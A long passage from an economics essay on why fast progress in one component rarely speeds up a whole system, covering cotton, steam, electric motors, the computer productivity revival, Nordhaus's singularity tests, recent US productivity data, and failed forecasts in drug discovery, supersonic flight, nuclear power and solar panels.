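As in the ten-hour job, the order of the improvements strongly affected how much each one achieved. Suppose a length of cloth takes six hours of spinning and one hour of weaving. A shuttle that doubles the speed of weaving cuts the total from seven hours to six and a half, which raises output per hour of work by 8 percent. Spinning machines that work 100 times faster then cut the total to 34 minutes, almost a twelvefold gain. If a power loom then makes weaving six times faster, the total falls to less than nine minutes, a further gain of nearly fourfold. If the same loom had arrived before the spinning machines, it would have saved 25 minutes out of six and a half hours, a gain of only 7 percent.

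Cotton became far more productive, but its effect on national growth was modest. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated in 1981 that total factor productivity in cotton grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, making the industry almost eight times as productive. This is much less than the gain in spinning, partly because it includes weaving and counts raw cotton and machinery as inputs. Cotton's sales averaged about 7 percent of national income. Multiplying this share by the productivity growth rate gives a contribution of 0.18 percentage points a year to national growth.

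Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley concluded that the whole economy had also grown more slowly than historians used to think. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated that British output grew about 2 percent a year from 1780 to 1800 and 3 percent a year from 1800 to 1831. Crafts and Harley's 1992 estimates were about 1.4 and 1.9 percent, mainly because they gave cotton and the other famous industries a smaller weight. Since the population was growing quickly, output per person rose by roughly a third of a percent a year in the first period and half a percent in the second.

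Some economic historians think Britain's Industrial Revolution brought rapid progress to a few industries and little elsewhere. Peter Temin challenged this view in 1997 with evidence from trade. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain should have begun importing the other manufactured goods it had once exported. It kept exporting many of them, which suggests that their makers had improved too. Historians still disagree about how widely progress spread, but even Temin's evidence doesn't imply that cotton alone transformed the national growth rate within a generation.

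Steam took longer than cotton to raise productivity. In 2004 Crafts estimated how much steam had added to the growth of British labour productivity, counting both better engines and the extra capital that firms invested in them.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker-hour (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
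| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but its largest contribution to growth came about a century later. Early engines burned so much coal that in many places they were hardly cheaper than a waterwheel. Britain had only about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, compared with roughly two million in 1870. Steam became important for the whole economy after engineers learned to use high pressure safely and economically, and after railways and steamships gave it more uses. In terms of the bottleneck argument, the local speedup and the share of the economy it applied to both started small and grew.

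### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to a San Francisco Fed timeline (2026), commercial electric lighting emerged in 1879, but electric motors did not transform factories until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The shafts had to turn all day even if only a few machines were running. Factories usually had several storeys so that every machine could be close to the engine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work was done the same way.

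The larger savings came when each machine got its own motor, a system called unit drive. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in better-lit, single-story buildings with lighter walls, and could stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running. This usually required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still worked. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919.

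Total factor productivity in US manufacturing then rose by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, after barely growing in the previous decade. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors, because industries that installed more of them also tended to accelerate more. This comparison cannot fully separate the effect of motors from that of other changes, such as assembly lines. Unlike Harberger's examples, this surge resembled yeast, since almost every branch of manufacturing took part. The surge also continued after the boom ended. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, despite the Great Depression.

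David wrote about electricity because he had the computer in mind. Three years earlier, Solow had written in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox. David replied that computers might be at the stage electric motors had reached around 1900, when firms had bought the new machines but had not yet reorganized their work around them.

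A simpler answer is that computers were still a small part of the economy. In the early 1990s Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers made up only about 2 percent of business capital, so they could not contribute much to growth even if they earned very high returns. Crafts later argued that the paradox came from unrealistic expectations. By his estimates, computing had already contributed more to American growth before the mid-1990s than steam ever did to British growth. Both explanations are compatible with David's, and the next ten years brought some evidence for both.

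### The computer revival

American productivity growth doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for nearly a decade. Fortune (2026) concludes that the long lull beforehand "proved to be just a lag". In 2013 David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel broke down growth in output per hour by source, in percentage points a year.

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
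| From using more computers, software and communications equipment | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| From higher productivity in making them | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| From everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

About half of the 1.5-point acceleration came directly from information technology, split almost equally between the firms that made it and the firms that used it. The other half came from everything else, but much of this was probably connected with computers too. When a retailer bought a stock-control system, the purchase was counted under information technology. If the retailer then reorganised its warehouses and needed fewer people per sale, that gain was counted in the last row, with everything else.

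Industry data support this reading. In 2002 the economist Kevin Stiroh found that industries that produced information technology or used it heavily accounted for virtually all of the revival. A 2001 study by the consulting firm McKinsey traced nearly all of the acceleration to six sectors: wholesaling, retailing, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In retailing, McKinsey gave much of the credit to Walmart, whose large stores and efficient distribution forced competitors to improve. Only some of Walmart's methods required computers.

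This is the best modern case of a boom in one part of the economy lifting the average. Several conditions made it possible. Computers began improving faster, as shown by their prices, which fell by about 15 percent a year in the early 1990s and then about twice as fast. Buyers bought so much more equipment in response that computing's share of income rose in the late 1990s. The industries that learned to use computers, particularly retailing and wholesaling, were also much larger than the industry that made them.

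All three conditions weakened after about 2004. The measured fall in computer prices slowed, computing's share of income declined, and the firms that had rebuilt their supply chains could not make the same savings again. In the table, information technology accounts for 0.86 points of the 1.5-point fall in growth. John Fernald at the San Francisco Fed found that growth slowed before the financial crisis, mainly in industries that produced or heavily used information technology. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth throughout the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, still roughly half the rate of the boom.

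The extra 1.5 points a year over nine years left output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. That gain remained after the boom ended, so the revival looks more like a large level effect spread over nine years than a growth effect. If computers had kept making further improvements easier to invent throughout the economy, growth should not have fallen all the way back to its earlier rate. Growth might have fallen even lower without computers, as Jones suggested, but growth accounting cannot test this.

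### Uneven progress among suppliers

A boom in one part of the economy might fail to help other parts, or even hold them back. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) offers this as a partial explanation for slow American productivity growth despite rapid progress in electronics.

Acemoglu and colleagues focus on how industries innovate, not how much they produce. They hypothesize that an industry's success in innovation depends on complementary innovations among its suppliers. For example, carmakers had good motors and, later, excellent electronics, but electric cars remained impractical for most drivers until their heavy batteries improved. In this account, a slow supplier can prevent improvements elsewhere, not just limit their benefit as in Amdahl's law.

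To test the idea, the three economists combined productivity data for American manufacturing industries with patent data and records of which industries buy from which. For each industry, they calculated the average productivity growth of its suppliers and the variance, a measure of how unequal that growth was. An industry with two equally important suppliers that both improve by 4 percent has the same average as one whose suppliers improve by 8 percent and zero, but a lower variance. The hypothesis implies that the first industry should have faster productivity growth, and on average, industries with more evenly improving suppliers did.

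Productivity growth became more unequal among American industries after the 1980s. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did between 1997 and 2007, close to its rate in the two preceding decades. They find that the same mechanism accounts for a substantial share of the slowdown in several other industrialised countries.

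There are reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. Variance depends on squared differences, so a few electronics suppliers with very large measured gains can dominate it, and industries that buy a lot of electronics may differ from others in many ways. The timing is also awkward, because most of the decade from 1997 to 2007 falls within the computer revival, when productivity across the economy was growing unusually fast. The published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* criticises the paper for not addressing the main turning points since the Second World War (the slowdown of the early 1970s, the acceleration of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s) and traces the problem to the study's main dataset, which covers manufacturing. Uneven innovation may well have held manufacturing back, but it does not yet convincingly explain the changes in national growth.

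According to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, the three economists expect "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if the lagging industries start to catch up, though they call this prediction strong and "perhaps even rash". The takeoff would resemble the late jump in the ten-stage process, except that industries held back by their suppliers would also begin to innovate faster. The electric car offers some small-scale support, since cheaper batteries turned a long-delayed product into a large industry, but no national economy has yet provided a comparable test.

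### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) took the opposite approach and asked what the accounts should look like if a takeoff were already on its way. He uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which growth increases sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread ever faster through the economy.

His main scenario depends on an elasticity of substitution above one between labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. As machines improve, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on them. National growth is an average weighted by these shares, so it accelerates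 even though technology improves at a constant rate. With an elasticity below one, growth would slow instead, as in Baumol's example.

Even in this favourable case, the approach can take a long time. With an elasticity of 1.25, each doubling of effective capital relative to labour raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by only about 15 percent. If capital starts with a third of all income, reaching 90 percent takes about 21 such doublings. At 10 percent growth a year, that is around 150 years, although a richer society would also build more machines and so get there sooner.

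Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with mostly American data. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 percent. Four of the six trends went in the opposite direction from the predictions, including productivity growth, which was slowing. Capital's share was rising, but not quickly. According to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

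The tests are good evidence that the economy was not already accelerating when Nordhaus did his work, but weaker evidence about a takeoff that depends on clearing bottlenecks. In an economy with an elasticity below one, better machines would first reduce capital's share, and the takeoff would come only once they had taken over most of the slow tasks. An economy could therefore appear to fail Nordhaus's tests at first and still end up growing rapidly. The tests would also miss an acceleration that began inside AI research, because that industry is too small to affect national averages until its products spread. Still, anyone who predicts such an acceleration has to explain why it should happen when past trends show no sign of it.

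### American productivity up to late 2026

Productivity has improved since the 2010s, though it is growing more slowly than in the computer revival. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these annual averages for private business outside farming.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
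| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

The latest quarterly figures look stronger. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though it was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Single quarters are unreliable, and the Bureau has already revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the Bureau will probably revise its third-quarter productivity figure upwards too.

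Labour's share of output fell to 53 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling share, but the share can also fall for reasons that have little to do with machines, such as higher profit margins.

Output per hour has risen faster than total factor productivity because firms have also given their workers more equipment. In 2025 extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to the growth of output per hour, slightly more than total factor productivity did. The difference matters for AI because growth accounting treats the servers in a new data centre as capital, and total factor productivity rises only if the economy gets more out of them than their measured cost. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy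 has moved into a period of high growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability is 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

The researchers then repeated the exercise using only data up to 1997, about two years into the computer revival. The probabilities were again rising but uncertain, and more optimistic when based on output per hour. This similarity shows that a model of this kind could not have identified the revival early with any confidence. It doesn't make another revival likely, since the model would presumably also respond to bursts of growth that soon faded.

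*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) ranks American industries much as Harberger did. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, roughly twice the rate of the 2010s, but industries producing about 36 percent of value added supplied the entire net gain. Progress was less widespread than before the pandemic. Retailing, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed most, as they had in the 2010s.

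According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, total factor productivity fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023, while it rose by 1.6 percent in private business as a whole.

In Çakır Melek and Miller's data, productivity typically grew about two percentage points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation in productivity growth between industries. The direction of causation is unclear, because fast-growing and well-managed industries may simply adopt AI sooner. AI use explains less than 3 percent of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth have changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution increased more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report using AI much less.

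The national accounts also have no separate entry for AI, as Axios points out, so economists must infer its contribution from broader categories of investment and trade. Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. The investment boom therefore adds less to measured growth than the size of the spending suggests, and most of what it has added so far comes from building data centres rather than from using AI.

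Even a perfectly measured effect of AI would be hard to see for some years. Total factor productivity grew 3.9 percent in 2021, fell 1.1 percent in 2022 and grew 1.6 percent in 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED database (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). Syverson attributes most of the swing in labour productivity during the pandemic to temporary changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. If growth in more normal times varies by about one percentage point around its average, economists would need about four years of data to detect an AI contribution of one point a year with the usual statistical confidence, and about 16 years to detect half a point. Generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022, so national figures could by now reveal an effect as large as the computer revival, but not one a third of that size.

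## Forecasts of compounding progress that failed

Growth accounting measures an invention's contribution after the fact, but people who plan research, order aircraft or license power stations have to estimate it in advance. They have often assumed that rapid progress in one component would speed up progress in the whole system, which did not happen in drug discovery, air travel or nuclear power.

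A forecast counts as a failure here if someone claimed at a known date that fast progress in a component would improve some larger, measurable result, and the result fell well short of the claim. Whether a forecast failed can depend on when it is judged. The forecast that computers would raise national productivity looked like a failure in 1987, when Solow made his remark, but looked much better ten years later.

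Cases chosen because they failed can help identify what got in the way, but they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Estimating a failure rate requires a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the results. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Most of these forecasts were about single inventions, so even this list provides little evidence about how often progress in one component fails to speed up the whole system.

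### Better tools and more expensive drugs

In 2001 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that a new drug cost about $880 million to develop, and that genomics, the large-scale study of genes, could save nearly $300 million of that. Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues at Tufts University estimated the cost per drug, in 2013 dollars, at about $1 billion for drugs that entered human trials between 1983 and 1994, and about $2.6 billion for those that entered between 1995 and 2007. Both figures include the money spent on failures and the cost of tying up capital for years. Costs rose instead of falling, though this isn't a clean test of the forecast because many of the later drugs were already in trials by 2001.

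In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They named the trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

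Meanwhile, the tools of drug research improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the earlier paper's list of gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The working hours needed to determine a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over 50 years. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

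Amdahl's law explains why gains like these might achieve little, but not why the cost of a drug rose so much. Suppose the improved tools had accounted for half of that cost in 1950 and then become free. If nothing else had changed, the cost would have halved. For the total to rise a hundredfold, the other half must have become 200 times as expensive.

In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives most weight to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, generic versions often sell for about a tenth of the original price and work just as well. They filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 percent. A new drug for high blood pressure would have to beat several good ones that cost almost nothing, so companies invest in diseases where research has had less success, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

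Scannell's argument differs slightly from the usual one that ideas get harder to find. He thinks it is still easy to come up with ideas for treating these diseases. But very few of the ideas work, and companies have to run expensive human trials to find out which ones do.

The figures behind Eroom's law are rough. The FDA asks for much more evidence now than it did in the early 1960s, so an approval doesn't mean the same thing throughout the series. Counting approvals also gives a drug that barely helps anyone the same weight as one that transforms the treatment of a disease. Scannell acknowledges both problems but points out that several financial measures of research productivity have also declined.

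### How well laboratory tests predict human results

Before a company tries a drug on patients, it tests many candidates on proteins, cells and animals. Scannell and Bosley compare the value of running more of these tests with that of running better ones. They measure a test's quality by how well its results correlate with results in patients, which they call its predictive validity. The correlation is one if the test ranks candidates exactly as human trials would, and zero if its ranking is no better than chance.

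In their model, a company takes forward only the candidates that score above a threshold. The more candidates it can screen, the higher it can set the threshold. The table uses their formula to show the chance that a candidate the company chooses would work in patients, assuming 1 percent of all candidates would.

| Correlation with results in patients | Best 1 in 1,000 chosen | Best 1 in 10,000 chosen | Best 1 in 100,000 chosen |
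|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |

A company that chooses the best candidate in 1,000, using a test with a correlation of 0.5, succeeds 23 percent of the time. If the correlation drops to 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates doesn't quite make up for the loss. If it drops to 0.3, the company has to screen more than 10,000 times as many to get back to 23 percent. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug research would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise but consider a tenfold increase in screening a big improvement.

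Adding more tests is a poor substitute for using a more accurate one. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients and each test passes the best tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients finds one working drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. An extra test can even lower the success rate if it mostly agrees with the previous test but hardly predicts results in patients.

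Scannell and Bosley explain Eroom's law by arguing that good laboratory models fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Infected animals, for example, predicted well which antibiotics would work in people. Companies found effective antibiotics, and once the patents expired, there was little money in finding more. Researchers still use the poor models for Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers because those models never led to a cure. The average quality of the models in use can therefore fall even as each one gets faster. In the mid-20th century, doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients. This was slow, and often unethical by today's standards, but it showed very well what would work in people.

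If this hypothesis is right, past success made the limiting step worse, which would help explain a decline that a fixed bottleneck can't. Nobody can give thousands of untested compounds to patients to see how well laboratory tests ranked them, so nobody has measured these correlations precisely, let alone tracked them over 60 years. A small unmeasured decline in the correlations could explain Eroom's law, but it could also explain many other histories.

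### The recovery since 2010 and drugs designed with AI

The decline stopped around 2010. According to Scannell, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year before then and has approved roughly twice as many since. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports that the industry's research spending, adjusted for medical prices, rose by about 26 percent between 2008 and 2019. Very roughly, approvals per dollar rose by 60 percent, enough to undo about six of the 60 years of decline. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) used the histories of more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017 and also found a recent rise in productivity. Approvals still vary a lot from year to year, with 37 in 2022 and 55 in 2023.

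The recovery fits the argument about prediction. Genetic tests now make it easier to identify patients whose disease has a single, well-understood cause, and researchers can build laboratory models of these diseases that predict human results fairly well. Most such diseases are rare, so the average new drug has fewer potential patients than before. Common diseases with many causes have benefited much less.

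AI has so far helped most with the chemistry, already the faster part of the work. If the bottleneck is predicting whether a drug will work, AI should produce more candidates that are safe and behave well in the body, but not many more that work. Early results are consistent with this. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of molecules that companies had discovered with AI. Between 80 and 90 percent of the molecules passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 percent passed Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, close to the usual rate. However, only about ten molecules had completed Phase II, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to three quarters.

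Some later trials have gone well. In 2025 Insilico Medicine and its partners published a Phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI helped choose both the protein the drug targets and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, patients on the most effective dose had gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a much larger one will have to confirm the result. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two large late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that its inventors had designed using physics simulations and machine learning. This is stronger evidence that computers can design a good molecule. But an approved drug already worked by blocking the same protein, so the inventors didn't have to discover the target.

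In *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, Mark Gerstein, who teaches biomedical informatics at Yale, says researchers have had less success discovering drugs with AI than they had hoped. Scannell expects AI to be useful but not revolutionary in the near term, because the data on poorly understood diseases come from the same unreliable laboratory models, and an AI trained on those data would reproduce their faults.

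Doubling the share of drug candidates that succeed in human trials would save about as much money as making all the earlier laboratory work free. By DiMasi's estimates, the work done before human trials accounts for about 43 percent of the cost of a new drug. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, about 10 percent of the candidates that enter human trials win approval, and about 75 percent of development costs go on failures. If laboratory models became better at prediction and raised the success rate to 20 percent, a company would have to pay for four failures per approved drug instead of nine, which would save about 42 percent. The success rate would still have room to double again.

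### Faster aircraft and the rest of the journey

Aircraft speeds rose so steadily in the first half of the twentieth century that people expected them to keep rising. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 190 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570. If airliners had kept tripling their speed every 22 years, they would have cruised at more than 5,000 miles an hour by 2002.

Some forecasters drew a single curve through the speed records of every kind of vehicle, from trains to rockets. In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published one such curve in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. It rose so steeply that it implied almost unlimited speed by 1982. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has gone noticeably faster since.

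Official forecasts were more cautious, but they also assumed that passengers would benefit from faster aircraft. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. The Anglo-French Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976 at about 1,350 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of sound, but only 14 entered airline service. Air France and British Airways retired theirs in 2003, and the fastest scheduled transatlantic flights were again about as fast as a Boeing 707.

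Concorde cut the flight between London and New York from about seven hours to three and a half. Passengers also had to get to the airport, check in, collect their luggage and travel into the city. If this took four hours, the whole journey dropped from 11 hours to seven and a half, making it only 1.47 times faster. An aircraft twice as fast as Concorde would have cut it to five hours and 45 minutes. An instant flight would still have left four hours, making the journey 2.75 times faster than it was before Concorde. Faster flights make it more worthwhile to save time on the ground, but airport security checks have become longer since 2001.

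Fuel use and noise contributed to Concorde's failure, as did time on the ground. Flying faster than sound takes a lot of energy, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom was so loud that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which limited Concorde mainly to ocean routes. Many wealthy travellers were happy to pay to save three and a half hours, but there were too few of them to support a large fleet. The extra speed was worth less to everyone else than the flight times suggested, because it didn't shorten the time they spent on the ground.

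Aviation kept improving in ways other than speed. The 747 flew about as fast as the 707 but carried more than twice as many people, which helped make long flights affordable. A forecast of falling fares rather than rising speeds could have been right. In June 2025 the US president ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the country's ban on overland supersonic flight, which may remove one of Concorde's constraints. A replacement would still have to contend with fuel costs and the hours passengers spend on the ground.

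### Cheap fuel in expensive power stations

The best-known forecast about nuclear power is a poor example of a failed one. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage, reprinted by the history website All Our Yesterdays, he also predicted a world without famines and a much longer human lifespan. He mentioned "15 short years", but he seems to have meant the progress already made since the discovery of fission, so the only time frame he gave was the lifetime of the next generation.

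Some people have suggested that Strauss meant fusion, which nobody yet knew how to use for power, when he said "too cheap to meter". This Day in Quotes' *Too cheap to meter* notes that he used the phrase on other occasions when he was clearly talking about fission, the process used in today's reactors. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that Strauss did mean fission but was speaking for himself. Strauss had told his audience that he was about to indulge in personal predictions, and a former commissioner later said that nobody took this one very seriously.

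The commission's own planning forecasts are a better test. In the early 1970s it expected the United States to have around 1,000 large reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had 104, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity.

Nuclear power brought a huge local gain. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases nearly three million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of coal. But free fuel would make electricity from a new nuclear plant only about a tenth cheaper, even counting the cost of enriching the uranium and making it into fuel rods. Most of the cost comes from building the plant and financing its construction. Even free power stations wouldn't make electricity free, because roughly two fifths of a typical American household's electricity bill pays for delivery.

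Construction then became more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied five decades of American data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020). In *Nuclear Power*, a review of their paper, Van Doren reports that across the 107 plants of 1967 to 1978, the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Later plants built to a given design usually cost more than the first, whereas engineers expect costs to fall with practice.

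Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as engineering services and worker supervision, rather than from the reactor itself. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and stricter safety rules explain only part of this increase. On recent projects, workers took far longer to place the steel and concrete than the industry had planned.

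Conditions seemed better in France, where one state-owned utility ordered long series of similar reactors. But in 2010 Arnulf Grubler estimated that the real cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the first large series and the last. The French national audit office published better data in 2012, which show a much smaller rise. In South Korea, a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs had fallen over several decades. Nuclear construction therefore doesn't have to get more expensive everywhere, but the American forecasts depended on a fall in American costs that didn't happen.

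### Why solar panels kept getting cheaper

Solar power shows that fast progress in components can make a whole technology improve quickly. In 2018, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik found that the cost per watt of solar panels fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. Better efficiency, meaning panels turned more of the sunlight into electricity, contributed the most but accounted for less than a quarter of the fall. The rest came from cheaper silicon, thinner wafers, other cheaper materials, larger factories, less waste and several smaller changes.

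Higher panel efficiency was especially valuable because it reduced almost every other cost per watt. A panel that produces twice as much power from the same area needs half as much silicon, glass and factory time per watt, and less land and installation work. An improvement in nuclear fuel doesn't similarly reduce the cost of concrete. Amdahl's law doesn't limit efficiency gains in solar panels in the usual way, because it assumes that an improvement affects only one stage.

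Because so many things improved together, no single one held the price up for long. The cost of the other equipment in large solar farms fell as well. The investment bank Lazard estimated that the price of electricity from new solar farms was about 89 percent lower in 2019 than in 2009. The mistaken forecasts about solar were often too pessimistic, so a collection of only optimistic failures would leave them out. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual solar installations growing slowly or not at all, while actual installations rose steeply.

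Solar now has its own bottlenecks. In the United States, most of the price of a rooftop system covers labour, permits, finding customers and company overheads. If the panels were free, the price would fall by perhaps a sixth. Australian installers charge less than half as much per watt for similar systems, so much of the American cost must be avoidable. Installation may be easier to improve than nuclear construction, but progress in panels won't improve it.

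### How links between components slow progress

McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik offer a general explanation for such differences in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; final version 2011). They model a technology as a set of many components, each with its own cost. Engineers pick a component at random and try a new version, which also forces them to replace the components linked to it in the design. The engineers keep the new versions only if they cost less in total than the old ones.

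If changing a component doesn't affect any others, improvement is fairly easy. It does get harder, because the cheaper a component already is, the less likely a random new version is to be cheaper still. If every change affects two components, both new versions have to turn out well at the same time, and this becomes unlikely much faster. In the long run, the average cost follows this rule:

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(d × γ))

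Here d is the design complexity. If every change affects the same number of components, d equals that number. γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is one, halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to grow by a factor of 2 when d is one, 8 when d is three, and 1,024 when d is ten.

Cost can still fall by a steady percentage every year if the number of attempts keeps growing, much as Moore's law has relied on a growing number of researchers. If the total number of attempts grows by 20 percent a year, cost falls by about 17 percent a year when d is one, but only by about 6 percent when d is three.

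In most real designs, some components have many more links to other components than others do. Engineers can sometimes improve a difficult component by changing a different one that affects fewer parts. The components that are hardest to improve by any route determine the long-run pace. If there is only one of these, the cost of the technology barely moves for long periods and drops suddenly when somebody finds a better version. If there are many, the drops come at different times and add up to fairly smooth progress. The same process of trial and error can therefore produce either lumpy or steady progress. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up progress by designing technologies with fewer links between components.

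Under the model, one reason solar panels improved faster than nuclear plants may be that a panel maker can try a new way of sawing silicon without redesigning the frame, and will know within weeks whether it works. Moving a pipe in a nuclear plant can mean changing its supports, the nearby wiring and the safety analysis, and the next chance to try something different may be years away. This comparison is based on a rough impression of the two designs, not a count of the links between their parts.

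The model can't explain why nuclear costs went up, because the engineers it simulates reject every change that raises total cost. Real builders had to accept many such changes to meet safety rules or deal with site problems. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also criticises this and earlier models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery can give engineers new kinds of components to try, and it can provide the tools for finding them, as genetics has done for some rare diseases.

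In all four cases, the component with the most impressive improvement was a poor guide to what would limit the whole.

| Case | Local gain | Overall result | Limiting step | Cleared later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Perhaps 800 times as many molecules per chemist; DNA sequencing over a billion times faster | Approvals per research dollar fell about a hundredfold from 1950 to 2010 | Probably how well laboratory models predict results in patients | Partly, mainly for rare diseases and some cancers |
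| Supersonic travel | Atlantic flight time halved | Whole journey 1.47 times faster, for few passengers and only until 2003 | Fuel costs, noise and time on the ground | No |
| Nuclear power | Nearly three million times as much heat per kilogram of fuel | American plants became more expensive as more of them were built | Construction | Not in the United States; costs fell in South Korea |
| Solar panels | Efficiency, materials and factories all improved | Cost per watt fell about 97 percent from 1980 to 2012 | No lasting one for panels; installation and permits for American rooftops | Largely for solar farms; not yet for American rooftops |

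## What experiments and workplace data show about AI speedups

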